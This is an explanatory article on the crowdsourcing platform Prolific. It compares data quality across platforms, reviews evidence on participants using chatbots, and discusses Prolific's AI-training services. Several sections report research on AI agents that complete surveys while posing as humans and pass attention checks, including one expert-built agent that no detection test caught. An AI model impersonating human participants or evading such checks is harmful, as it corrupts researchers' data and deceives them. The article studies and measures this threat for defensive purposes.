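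The refund offer is misleadingly worded. Prolific promises a refund for agents its checks miss, but it pays only when its own bot check catches one. If an agent gets past the identity checks and then the bot check, the customer gets no refund, even with proof that the agent took part. Haycraft Mee describes the offer more accurately as covering agents missed by the "pre-study checks", but she also writes that customers qualify if they "detect" an agent, when Prolific's software has to detect it.

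The guarantee is also cheap to offer. If all roughly 400 flagged submissions had cost as much as a place in the corporate sleep study, the credits would have come to about £3,600 across a million submissions. The true figure depends on what those studies paid and how many submissions qualified. Because Prolific pays for every flag, it has a reason to keep the check from flagging too many people. That protects honest participants but could tempt the company to let doubtful cases through. There is no evidence that it has, though outsiders would find it hard to tell.

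The offer shows that Prolific expects its bot check to flag very few submissions, but not that every participant is human. Prolific concedes, in the part of its *Methodological Justification Pack* on answering reviewers, that no platform can guarantee zero contamination. The guarantee also doesn't cover AI assistance, which Prolific considers the more common problem. In July 2025, before the guarantee existed, Prolific was already advertising "100% human, ID-checked participants", as *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) noted. That description also fits people who paste ChatGPT's answers into surveys.

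## How its data compares with that of other platforms

Researchers have compared Prolific with other sources of participants since at least 2017. Most of these comparisons predate concerns about AI-generated answers, so they measure whether people pay attention, understand the instructions and tell the truth. Employees of the competing companies wrote some of the best-known papers, and the results depend heavily on settings that are easy to overlook.

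### How researchers measure data quality

Attention checks are the most common measure of data quality, but a pass rate means little unless the reader knows how hard the check was. Some only ask participants to select "strongly agree". Peer, Rothschild and colleagues (2021) used a harder one in *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research*, telling participants to answer "2" to one question, add 3 and give the total as their answer to the next.

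The same team tested comprehension by asking participants to summarise instructions in their own words. Two people then judged the summaries without knowing which platform each one came from. To test honesty, the team paid a small bonus for every number puzzle that participants claimed to have solved, and one of the puzzles had no solution.

Psychologists also look at internal consistency. They usually measure a trait with several similar questions, and a careful person's answers to them should point the same way. The standard statistic is Cronbach's alpha:

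α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the k answers ÷ variance of the total score)

If people click at random, their answers are unrelated, the two variances in the fraction are about equal and alpha is close to 0. If people answer consistently, the total varies much more than the separate answers do and alpha approaches 1. Good questionnaires word some questions in reverse, so people who agree with everything contradict themselves, and enough such people can push alpha below zero.

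Researchers can also repeat a famous experiment and see whether the known effect appears. For example, people choose differently between two health programmes when the outcomes are described as deaths instead of lives saved. Researchers can also calculate the cost per usable response, which is the total bill divided by the number of people who pass their checks.

### The early comparison with Mechanical Turk

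*Beyond the Turk* (Peer, Brandimarte and colleagues, 2017) compared Prolific with Mechanical Turk and CrowdFlower, another crowdwork site, in two studies. Prolific's data was about as good as Mechanical Turk's and better than CrowdFlower's, where participants failed more attention checks and known effects didn't appear. Prolific's participants were also more diverse and more honest than Mechanical Turk's, and less familiar with common experiments.

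*Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* (Cohen, Lempert and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies that found a marked rise in low-quality responses on Mechanical Turk from mid-2018. Some of Prolific's lead since then therefore comes from Mechanical Turk's decline.

### The dispute with CloudResearch

CloudResearch became Prolific's main rival for academic customers by selling its MTurk Toolkit, which recruited workers from Mechanical Turk but could block those the company had judged unreliable.

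Three of the five people who wrote the 2021 comparison worked for Prolific, including Damer, the co-founder, and Gordon, who later tested the bot check. In September 2020 the team recruited about 500 Americans from each of five sources without quality filters. Two of the sources were commercial panels run by Qualtrics and Dynata.

| | Prolific | CloudResearch Toolkit | Mechanical Turk | Qualtrics panel | Dynata |
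|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed both attention checks | 68.7% | 46.6% | 45.5% | 22.5% | 22.1% |
| Understood both sets of instructions | 81% | 45% | 42% | 52% | 51% |
| Didn't claim to solve the impossible puzzle | 84% | 55% | 55% | 78% | 69% |

Prolific came first on every row. The team paid £1.50 there and $1.50 on Mechanical Turk and CloudResearch, to match the usual hourly rates on each site. This gave Prolific a small advantage, because £1.50 was worth nearly 30% more than $1.50 at the time. Higher pay probably can't explain gaps of 20 to 40 percentage points.

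Peer and colleagues dated their preprint 10 January 2021, and Litman, Moss and colleagues, all CloudResearch staff, had a rebuttal ready 18 days later. *Reply to MTurk, Prolific or panels?* (2021) pointed out that Prolific's team had switched off filters that are on by default in CloudResearch's Toolkit and hadn't disclosed it. It also objected to the preprint's claim that using other platforms looked like a "market failure" and perhaps a misuse of research budgets. When the CloudResearch team repeated the study with the recommended filters, CloudResearch's data was better than Prolific's.

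Peer and colleagues responded with another study, run in March 2021, which they added to the published article. They also explained there that they had left the filters off because the commercial panels don't offer any, and the article no longer contains the line about market failure. For the new study, they accepted only people with at least 100 previous submissions and an approval rate of at least 95%, and they switched on CloudResearch's block on low-quality workers. The combined scores, out of 7, were 5.87 for Prolific, 5.78 for CloudResearch and 4.55 for Mechanical Turk. The difference between Prolific and CloudResearch was not statistically significant. CloudResearch's participants did better on attention, and Prolific's were slightly more honest about impossible puzzles (71% against 69%).

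The new study also offered people a better-paid follow-up that they were the wrong age for, to see who would claim to qualify. A programming error hid the age range from women, so only the men's answers are valid. Among men, 42.5% on Mechanical Turk lied about their age, against 10.5% on CloudResearch and 7.1% on Prolific. The difference between CloudResearch and Prolific could easily be due to chance.

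Each company's staff had therefore found their own platform better when they chose the settings, but the two performed equally well when both used filters. Both companies then advertised this result. Gordon (2021) presented it on Prolific's website as a test the company had run because it was "so confident" in its pool. On a sales page, CloudResearch called the same paper an even stronger endorsement of its own approach to quality.

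### How filters change Mechanical Turk's place

The two studies also show that CloudResearch's block list matters more than the approval threshold. The Mechanical Turk and CloudResearch samples in March 2021 came from the same pool of workers and had to meet the same threshold. The block list was the main difference between them, and it was enough to bring Mechanical Turk's workers level with Prolific's.

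Hauser, Moss and colleagues (2022), most of them CloudResearch staff, report in *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* that the company assessed about 165,000 Mechanical Turk workers and blocked 65,000 of them, or roughly 40%.

Filtering by approval rate does much less to screen out careless participants, because researchers rarely reject anyone. Cohen and colleagues note that universities generally expect researchers to pay everyone who finishes a study, so a careless worker can keep a high rating. In Peer and colleagues' 2020 samples, the typical participant on each of Prolific, CloudResearch and Mechanical Turk reported an approval rate of 98%. Prolific's customers reject so few submissions that an approval filter probably adds little there too, and Peer's team saw no noticeable difference in Prolific's data quality with and without one.

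### An independent comparison of cost

For *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (2023), Douglas, Ewell and Brauer asked CloudResearch, Prolific and Qualtrics how to get the best data from each, then gave an eight-minute survey to 2,729 Americans. Some were psychology students who took part for course credit, and the rest came from the three companies and Mechanical Turk. The researchers took no money from any platform.

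A response counted as usable only if the participant failed no more than one of five attention checks, took at least three minutes, and didn't share an IP address or location with anyone else in the sample. Any comment at the end had to make sense, and participants had to say that their own answers were good enough to use.

| Source | Usable responses | Total cost | Cost per usable response |
|---|---|---|---|
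| Prolific | 67.9% | $640 | $1.90 |
| CloudResearch Toolkit | 62.0% | $625 | $2.00 |
| Qualtrics panel | 53.2% | $2,500 | $8.17 |
| Students | 52.8% | $0 | $0 |
| Mechanical Turk | 26.4% | $575 | $4.36 |

Mechanical Turk was the cheapest paid source per person but cost more than twice as much as Prolific per usable response. About 83% of people on Prolific and 82% on CloudResearch could identify a video they had watched earlier in the survey, compared with 52% on Mechanical Turk. On a standard personality test, alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer related questions, was between 0.65 and 0.75 on Mechanical Turk, mostly well below the published norms, and between 0.79 and 0.90 on Prolific.

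The difference between Prolific and CloudResearch is less certain. Douglas and colleagues acknowledge that it shrinks if participants' opinions of their own answers are ignored, and it stops being statistically significant when they allow for differences in age, education and other characteristics. At least 98% of Prolific's participants passed each attention check, so the 67.9% doesn't mean that a third of them were careless. Most of the losses came from other conditions. For instance, about 10% shared a location with someone else, which can happen to two honest people in the same town.

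Prolific's participants passed almost all of Douglas and colleagues' attention checks but did much worse in Peer and colleagues' 2020 study because its checks were much harder. Pass rates from different papers therefore aren't directly comparable, and the ranking of platforms within one paper is more informative.

### Connect and the commercial panels

CloudResearch has since begun to phase out the Toolkit in favour of Connect, which, like Prolific, has its own pool of participants. The best comparison that includes Connect is *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples* (2026). Stagnaro and colleagues gave the same survey to 13,053 people from nine sources between June 2022 and November 2023. To see how closely each sample resembled the public, they compared it with the 2020 American National Election Studies, a large academic survey of US voters.

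Cohen and colleagues summarise the result as a trade-off between data quality and representativeness. Prolific and CloudResearch, including Connect, had better data but were less representative, while Lucid, which buys participants from many commercial panels, was more representative but had worse data. Mechanical Turk without a block list did badly on both.

According to Fabio Giglietto's published notes on the paper, Connect and Prolific were both in the top group for quality, with or without demographic quotas. The older Toolkit was in the middle, and Lucid was in the bottom group with unfiltered Mechanical Turk. Lucid's low quality may be partly because around 70% of its respondents used phones, against fewer than 10% on most other platforms. Two simple attention checks at the start of the survey raised average quality from 0.771 to 0.822 on the paper's index, with the biggest gains on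 the lowest-quality platforms. The checks did little harm to representativeness.

How much an unrepresentative sample matters depends on the question. The health-programme experiment worked equally well on every platform. In another experiment, Americans said how much the government should spend on either "welfare" or the poor. The wording changed the average answer on every platform, but differences by party, race and age appeared only in the more representative samples.

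Researchers often try to correct such samples by weighting, or counting answers from underrepresented groups more heavily. In this study, weighting recovered the average effects but not the differences between groups. This could happen if, for example, the few Republicans on a platform are unlike other Republicans, since giving their answers more weight doesn't make those answers more representative.

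Psychologists can therefore use Prolific or Connect with some confidence to test whether a change of wording affects people at all, but they may need a commercial panel and stricter attention checks to find out which groups it affects most. ChatGPT came out during the data collection, so newer data may not show the same ranking.

### Who the participants are

Peer and colleagues asked 129 researchers, mostly academics, which aspects of data quality mattered to them when choosing a platform. Comprehension, attention and honesty ranked highest. Fewer than 40% rated representativeness or participants' unfamiliarity with common experiments as important. The survey was informal, but it helps explain why so many comparisons focus on qualities in which Prolific does well.

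Prolific's pool is mostly British and North American. On 28 July 2026, Sehgal and colleagues counted 101,954 active participants in the United States, 53,504 in the United Kingdom and 12,785 in Canada. Together they make up 84% of the 200,000 participants Prolific reported in January, though the share would be lower if the pool has grown since. The pool still falls well short of Bradley's aim of getting researchers away from "weird" samples.

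A sample can also differ from the pool. Sehgal and colleagues recruited 2,500 people from the three countries without demographic quotas, and 71% of them were British, although British participants make up 32% of the pool in those countries. The time of day may explain this, since places go to whoever is online. Within each country, the sample resembled the pool on most characteristics, but people with fewer than 100 approved submissions were underrepresented in all three.

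Quotas for age, sex and ethnicity remove the most visible of these distortions, but they leave others:

- **Education.** In Douglas and colleagues' Prolific sample, 13% had no education beyond high school, and the figure was 27% in Peer and colleagues' 2020 sample. A 2016 study by Pew Research Center found an average of 21% across ten online samples, which was only about half the share among American adults.
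- **Politics.** Of the Prolific participants in Douglas and colleagues' sample, 68% were Democrats or leaned that way and 20% were Republicans or leaned that way. The Qualtrics panel was evenly split, but its average age was 64. Prolific's representative samples can correct for politics only by dropping ethnicity.
- **Old age.** Cohen and colleagues asked for only ten people over 75 on Prolific, because such sites have few of them. Just one of their 202 Prolific participants was 80 or older, compared with 35 of 211 from Prime Panels, CloudResearch's service for reaching commercial panels.

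*Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026) quotes advice from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the main professional body for US pollsters, that "claims of 'representativeness' should be avoided" with volunteer panels. By that standard, Prolific's product name "representative sample" is an overstatement.

### Experienced participants

Many Prolific participants have done hundreds of studies. In a survey by Douglas and colleagues, the median Prolific participant estimated having taken 170 surveys in the past year and 13.5 in the past week. The weekly figure would come to about 700 a year, so people are clearly bad at estimating this. Sehgal and colleagues collected participants' records, which are more reliable. The 408 people in their study, all regular ChatGPT users, made 712,930 submissions in a little over three years, an average of about 1,750 each, or at least ten a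 week. These people had already volunteered for earlier research, so they may be more active than most Prolific participants.

Taking many surveys doesn't seem to make people careless. In Douglas and colleagues' study, CloudResearch's participants reported taking the most surveys and gave some of the best data. In Stagnaro and colleagues' comparison, people who do many surveys also gave better answers than others. This is reasonable to expect, since regulars learn to read instructions and spot attention checks. Passing an attention check may therefore be weaker evidence of attention in a regular than in a newcomer.

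Repeated exposure harms experiments that rely on surprise. Someone who has seen the same health-programme question five times may recognise the trick and answer differently. Demographic quotas can't fix this, and an approval filter that requires 100 previous submissions makes it worse.

Prolific had fewer full-time survey takers than its rivals in 2020 and 2021. In Peer and colleagues' 2021 study, only 4% of Prolific participants called the site their main source of income, compared with 12% on CloudResearch and 30% on Mechanical Turk. The median Prolific participant spent two hours a week on the site, while the median was eight hours on each of the other two. But nearly a quarter of the Prolific participants also used Mechanical Turk, so someone who is new to Prolific may not be new to psychology experiments.

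### The TikTok surge of 2021

In July 2021, a blogger whose followers were mostly young women recommended Prolific on TikTok as a way to make money. Many of them joined, and studies without quotas filled up with young women.

Prolific's usual checks could not detect the problem because the new participants were real people, and nothing suggests that they were careless or dishonest. Researchers could see it only in participants' age and gender, but it could still distort their results. If 70% of women and 50% of men agree with a statement, a balanced sample would put support at 60%, but a sample with only 20% men would put it at 66%. A study started in June and repeated in August could therefore show a change in public opinion that never happened.

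Prolific's offer to credit its fees helped researchers who had already paid for skewed data. Its lasting change was to let customers set quotas, though these are optional. Its waiting list should also limit the effect of another surge in sign-ups.

Prolific samples that weren't balanced by sex could already skew female before the TikTok video, which made the problem worse. In data that Douglas and colleagues collected before the video, 68% of Prolific participants were women. Peer and colleagues' samples from September 2020 and March 2021 were both about 53% women.

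## How often participants answer with AI

Researchers have found that many people on Prolific get some of their answers from a chatbot. They have also shown that AI agents can complete whole surveys, but have found few signs of agents on Prolific so far.

### Early estimates of AI assistance

In an early study, Veselovsky and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarise text, then used keystroke records and AI-detection software to estimate how many had used a chatbot. They estimated 33–46%, according to *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026). Chatbots are especially well suited to summarising, so this figure is a poor guide to how often people use AI on ordinary questionnaires. In a later study, which Gordon of Prolific co-wrote, Veselovsky's team asked people not to use AI, but up to 24% still did, according to *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of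 Online Behavioural Research*.

In a survey by Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 34% of online participants said they used language models to help with open-ended questions. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, repeats the figure in a brief on survey fraud. The 34% may include people who did this once as well as people who do it every day, and the researchers didn't check the answers against participants' behaviour.

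The highest figure for AI use on Prolific is 45%, but the preprint and published versions of the paper describe it differently. In their 2025 preprint, Rilla, Werner and colleagues reported seeing "evidently LLM-mediated responses" in up to 45% of submissions. The version published in *Nature Communications*, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026), describes a pilot study in which 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. Copying or pasting is much weaker evidence of AI use because people also copy phrases to look them up, which is why Xu and Malkin didn't count a single copy or paste as a sign of AI use.

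### The same survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk

Xu and Malkin's own study was closer to everyday research. In July and August 2025, they asked 250 Americans how they felt about drones collecting data on them, using both multiple-choice and open-ended questions. They paid $15 an hour and accepted only people with approval rates above 98%. They flagged anyone who repeatedly moved text between the survey and somewhere else, and anyone who admitted to using AI.

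| Group | People | Flagged for AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific, 5-minute survey | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific, 10-minute survey | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific, 5-minute survey, asked not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk, 5-minute survey | 49 | 83.7% |

In a fifth group, the researchers stopped 51 Mechanical Turk workers from copying and pasting. Suspected AI use fell but stayed above 27.5%, and 29.4% of the workers now gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that needed a sentence.

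Chance can't explain the gap between the platforms, but it could easily explain the differences among the three Prolific groups, where the counts were four people, one and zero. The true rate in the group with zero could still be as high as about 7%, so the result doesn't prove that asking people to avoid AI works, though Prolific's internal tests also suggest that it does.

Xu and Malkin acknowledge that they could not confirm who had used AI. They report that 67.4% of suspected AI users answered a comprehension question correctly, against 90.9% of the others, although the chatbots they tried all got it right. This gap may mostly reflect the difference between the two platforms. The percentages in the table imply that 41 of the 46 people they flagged were on Mechanical Turk, where careless answers were common long before ChatGPT.

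### Matching ChatGPT histories with Prolific records

Sehgal and colleagues compared participants' ChatGPT histories with their Prolific submission records, so they did not need a detector in the survey. Earlier in 2026, 767 Prolific participants who used ChatGPT at least weekly had donated their chat histories to an unrelated study. That summer, the researchers asked them for their submission records as well. They received records from 425 people, and 408 of these people had usable records. Both sets of records include times, so the researchers could look for messages that people sent to ChatGPT between starting and finishing a study. This method also catches people who type out ChatGPT's reply instead of pasting it.

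The records covered 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. In 12,564 of them, the participant had sent ChatGPT at least one message during the study. Some of these messages were unrelated to the study, so the researchers used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to sort them. It classified 7,100 submissions, or 1.00% of the total (95% confidence interval 0.72% to 1.32%), as ones where ChatGPT had supplied an answer or a substantial part of one. Sehgal checked 100 of the submissions by hand and agreed with the model on 88.

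Of these people, 68.4% had used ChatGPT in a study at some point, but only 13.5% had used it in at least 2% of their submissions. Just 21 people made 64.1% of the assisted submissions, averaging more than 200 each, while the other 258 users averaged about ten. The published percentages imply that even the 21 used it in only about one submission in eighteen. Without them, the overall rate would be 0.40%.

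Participants seem to ask ChatGPT about particular questions rather than hand over the whole study. In 40% of assisted submissions, the participant sent a single message. In the rest, the time between the first and last message was typically 29% of the time spent on the study. But 55.1% of assisted submissions included help with something personal or subjective, such as an attitude or a rating, so researchers may be recording opinions that the participants don't hold.

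Participants used AI more in longer and better-paid studies. The rate didn't rise over the three years, which is surprising given how much chatbots improved in that time.

Participants risk very little money by using AI, since customers approve AI-assisted work as readily as other work. The researchers found the 60 cases in which participants ignored a ban and were still paid by searching the text participants had given ChatGPT for an instruction not to use AI. The count doesn't show how common rule-breaking is, because the researchers could see a study's instructions only if the participant had pasted them in. Some of the customers in those cases may never have looked at the answers and let the review period run out.

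### Asking participants directly

The same researchers surveyed 2,500 Prolific participants in July 2026. They asked 504 of them whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a Prolific study, and 11.3% said yes. People might be embarrassed to admit this, so the other 1,996 took part in a list experiment. Each person saw a list of statements and reported only how many were true. Some of the lists included an extra statement about using AI on Prolific. The difference between the average counts with and without that statement gives an estimate of how many people had used AI, without revealing which ones. The estimate was 14.2%, which is not significantly different from the direct answer.

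Both figures are far below the 68.4% among people who donated their histories. In a follow-up survey, 63.4% of participants said they used ChatGPT at least weekly. If 68.4% of those had used it in a study, the share across the platform would be at least 43%. The donors were unusually active, so they had many more chances to try it. Some people in the survey had probably also forgotten using it. A list experiment protects people from embarrassment, but it doesn't correct for forgetting, such as when someone asked ChatGPT about one question two years ago.

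### How far to trust the 1% figure

The 1% could be too low. About three quarters of the donors used another chatbot more than once a month, and the researchers didn't collect those histories. Donors could also have deleted conversations before donating, although they didn't know at the time that anyone would ask for their Prolific records. The 1% could also be too high, because weekly ChatGPT users probably get more help from AI than other participants.

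If the donors used other chatbots in studies as often as ChatGPT, the rate would be roughly 2%. If participants who don't use ChatGPT weekly never had any AI help, the rate for the whole platform would be roughly 0.6%. A larger worry is that people who break the rules every day are probably the least willing to share their chats. Because 5% of people account for nearly two thirds of the assistance, missing a few heavy users could change the estimate substantially. The true rate on Prolific could reasonably be anywhere from 0.5% to 3%, but a rate of 30% across all studies would be very hard to reconcile with these records.

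### Why the estimates run from 0% to 35%

Sehgal and colleagues put the range of published estimates at 0% to 35%, and some of the Mechanical Turk figures are higher still. Much of the disagreement comes from counting different things:

| Researchers | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Mechanical Turk workers who used AI to summarise text | 33–46% |
| Zhang, Xu and Alvero | People who said they used AI for open-ended questions | 34% |
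| Xu and Malkin | Prolific participants flagged in one survey | 0–8% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific participants who said they had ever used AI in a study | 11–14% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Weekly ChatGPT users who had ever used it in a study | 68.4% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions in which ChatGPT helped | 1.00% |

The last two rows describe the same 408 people. AI assistance looks almost universal or very rare among them, depending on whether one counts people or submissions. Researchers usually care about submissions, since those make up the data.

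The type of task matters nearly as much. Lin's review, *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026), puts reported AI use at close to a third in text-heavy crowdwork. Researchers studying AI use have good reason to choose such tasks, because AI use is more common in them, but this makes their results a poor guide to how often participants use AI on rating scales.

Participants' own reports of AI use can be wrong in either direction. In Xu and Malkin's study, none of the 150 Prolific participants admitted to using AI, not even the five the researchers had flagged. Many Mechanical Turk participants did admit it, but the researchers suspect that some were clicking at random.

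Detectors can also overestimate AI use. When it is rare, wrongly flagging a few participants who didn't use AI can make it look several times more common than it is.

### The dispute over AI agents

Worry about AI agents answering surveys grew sharply in November 2025, when PNAS published Westwood's *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025). Westwood built an agent that answers surveys by itself, and it passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. He concluded that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer comes from a human, according to the abstract reprinted in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025).

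Westwood showed what an agent could do, but not that anyone was using one to earn money on survey platforms. In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) extended his warning to behavioural experiments. Odd patterns in response times led them to suggest that bots might already have entered one of their own Prolific datasets.

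Chetverikov reanalysed their data in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* (2026) and compared it with data from a similar task that people had done offline. He concluded that the concerns were unfounded and that building a bot for a particular experiment wouldn't be profitable. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* (2026), Van der Stigchel's team accepted that response times weren't enough to identify bots, but posted videos of bots performing three typical experiments, made only by prompting an AI model. This weakens Chetverikov's economic argument, since an afternoon of prompting is much cheaper than weeks of programming. The videos aren't evidence that such bots were on Prolific.

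Westwood and Frederick answered the letter in PNAS with an article whose title calls AI contamination "real and substantial". They had audited one platform, looking for unusual typing speeds and pasted text. These methods can catch both agents and people who paste a chatbot's answers, so the audit was weak support for the claim that agents in particular were taking over surveys.

One of the main complaints by Rothschild, Barari and colleagues in *Reply to Westwood* (2026) is that Westwood mixes up AI assistance, agents that complete a survey after a person gives them the link, and agents that run a platform account with no human involvement. The last kind would need to get through sign-up, build a believable history and avoid the checks for coordinated accounts. They also object that Westwood withheld his code, and that he and Frederick didn't publish their questionnaire or explain how they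 recruited people. PNAS rejected the reply in May 2026, and they posted it online as submitted.

Of the reply's five writers, Gordon works at Prolific and Rothschild used to advise the company. The reply's point about the three kinds of AI use is still correct, but the middle kind may be more serious than the reply suggests, because identity checks don't stop a verified participant from handing each study to an agent.

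Prolific's complaint that Westwood has not published the code is also awkward for the company, because Westwood has the same objection to its bot check. Publishing either tool would probably help people cheat, so letting trusted outsiders test both would be a sensible compromise.

### Measuring how common agents are

For the largest attempt to count agents, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon and his colleagues recruited 5,200 people in 13 groups from ten platforms and used Prolific's bot check to look for agents. They flagged 11–16% of the responses from Mechanical Turk and at most about 1% from every other platform. They also had three chatbots take the survey. The chatbots outscored humans on nearly every measure of quality, but the flagged responses did not.

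The study has a conflict of interest. Prolific paid for it, two of the team worked there and the check was the company's own. Retraction Watch reported that Gordon's team also recruited people with high approval ratings, and agents would probably be more common in newer accounts. In an open letter in May 2026, Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, used the results to call the threat "more hypothetical than empirical" on the platforms that researchers actually use.

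Researchers from several business schools and universities, led by Grace Zhang at the University of Chicago, have since done a smaller study with their own tests. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, which PNAS published in October 2026, they describe trying 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept the five that caught many agents and almost no humans, then counted how many people on each platform failed at least one:

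| Source | People | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

Prolific had the lowest rate of any platform, but its differences from Connect and from the in-person group aren't statistically significant. The 6.0% includes humans who fail by accident and people who paste in an answer, so it isn't an estimate of agents. The best single test, based on how people type, flagged no one in the in-person group and three people (1.5%) on Prolific. The 1.5% is close to Gordon's figure, even though the two teams used different methods and only one had a stake in the result.

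A week later, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) wrote in a commentary, *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, that agents posing as humans are "already corrupting" the surveys on which societies rely. The Prolific result doesn't support this. The Mechanical Turk result could, though some of those participants may have been scripted bots or careless humans. Mechanical Turk has announced that it stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, so new researchers can no longer choose the platform with the worst problem.

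Neither count would include agents good enough to pass every test. Zhang's team commissioned one from an expert who knew which tests the team would use, and never caught it. The agent averaged 22.5 minutes on a survey that took humans about eight, and each run cost $6.23 for a $1 reward. But this only shows that one very good agent was too expensive to be profitable in 2026, and AI models have been getting cheaper quickly.

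### Cheaper and more capable agents

Other researchers have already found cheaper agents, though these were easier to catch. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, had nine set-ups take the same survey 40 times each. Three used free AI models on the team's own computer, so each run cost only electricity. The others cost between $0.04 and $1.81 a survey. Eight of the nine cost less to run than the £0.75 (roughly $1) the researchers had paid each Prolific participant for the survey, not counting the price of the computer or the time spent setting up.

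Each of the nine agent set-ups failed at least one of the researchers' checks, but no single check caught them all. The agents differed most clearly from people in the wording of their open-ended answers. The researchers therefore recommend combining several checks and keeping some open-ended questions. This partly conflicts with the practice of dropping such questions because participants might paste in AI text.

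Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026), in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, tested three small free models on their own mock survey. The models usually finished it and always passed the attention checks on both question pages. The 600 runs took about three hours on one machine, or about 18 seconds each if they ran one after another. That speed would stand out immediately on Prolific. The mock survey also had no identity check, account history or limit on how many studies someone could take at once.

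Rilla and colleagues say that current estimates of agent prevalence are a poor guide to the future, because much of the reassurance depends on agents being expensive to run. They are probably right about cost, but cheaper AI doesn't reduce the risk of losing a verified account on a platform like Prolific. Gordon himself told Retraction Watch that he no longer feels confident predicting online sampling even a couple of months ahead.

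### How much AI answers could bias a result

The damage depends on how different the AI answers are from the human ones they replace. Take an opinion survey in which a share *p* of the answers come from AI:

error in the average = *p* × (average AI answer − average human answer)

Sehgal and colleagues cite a projection by Westwood and Frederick in which 4.4% AI assistance raised a result by 2.3 percentage points. That implies a very large gap, about 52 points, between answers with and without AI. If 1% of submissions were AI-assisted, the same gap would shift the result by about half a point. The largest possible gap, with every human answering no and every chatbot answering yes, would shift it by one point. By comparison, an ordinary survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points.

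Experiments work differently, because researchers compare two groups. Suppose one group reads a message and the other doesn't, and the message moves people's answers by 0.40 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. If AI gives the same answers in both groups, those submissions show no effect at all and dilute the result:

observed effect = (1 − *p*) × true effect

With 10% AI assistance, the observed effect is 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.36, which matches a simulation that Sehgal and colleagues cite. Smaller effects need larger samples to detect, and the number of people needed grows with one over the square of the effect. For the usual 80% chance of detecting the effect, the numbers are:

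| Share of AI-assisted submissions | Observed effect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | about 98 |
| 1% | 0.396 | about 100 |
| 10% | 0.36 | about 121 |

At the rate Sehgal's team measured, a researcher could make up for the loss by adding two people to each group. At a rate of 10%, the study would need nearly a quarter more participants, which would be expensive but feasible.

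The formula assumes that AI answers the same way whichever message it sees, which won't always be true. A chatbot may recognise a famous experiment and give the textbook answer for each group. The AI answers would then show the expected effect even if the humans' answers didn't, and larger samples would make researchers more confident in a false result.

Even low rates of AI use can distort studies of rare things. If 2% of people have had some unusual experience, and AI adds another 1% who claim to have had it, the estimate is 3%, which is 50% too high. Low rates can also distort studies of subjects on which AI users differ from everyone else. Grace Zhang's team asked people how ethical it is to complete surveys with AI. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people the team had met in person. When the team removed everyone who had failed a test for AI use, the Mechanical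 Turk average fell to 1.22, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

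## Human feedback and test data for AI developers

Careless answers can do more damage in AI development than in an academic study, where they make one estimate wrong. A developer that trains a model on them can build the mistakes into a product that millions of people use, so developers have a strong reason to pay for careful participants.

By October 2023, three months after its Series A, Prolific had posted a small dataset of human feedback on social reasoning to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. It has since built separate tools and participant groups for AI work.

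### What developers buy

On sales pages such as Prolific's *End-to-end evaluation and training data. Managed for you* and Prolific's *Train AI models with multimodal data from real people*, the company offers work of several kinds:

| Work | What participants do | How the developer uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Preference comparisons | Choose the better of two answers, or rank several | To train a model towards the answers people prefer |
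| Example answers | Write a good answer to a prompt | To train a model to imitate it |
| Annotation | Label or describe text, images, audio or video | To train a model to recognise the same things |
| Fact-checking | Check the claims in a model's answer | To find and correct false statements |
| Red teaming | Try to make a model behave badly | To fix faults before users find them |
| Evaluation | Use a model and judge it | To compare versions or decide whether one is ready |

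Some of this work needs experts who know what the model will be used for. Bhatia, who works for Prolific, argued in Business Reporter's *Bridging the instruction gap* (2026) that a cardiologist can't properly judge a diagnostic model without knowing whether hospitals will use it for emergencies or routine screening.

Some developers also want to know why people prefer an answer. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people from 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four answers to each. Ranking is efficient because an order of four answers contains six comparisons. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same people also rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could add their own. When the prompt asked whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, participants wanted evidence from real trials and arguments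 on both sides. Developers call such a list of criteria a rubric and can use it to score answers that no participant has seen. OpenAI didn't name the company that recruited these people, so the project isn't evidence that it uses Prolific.

### How comparisons train a model

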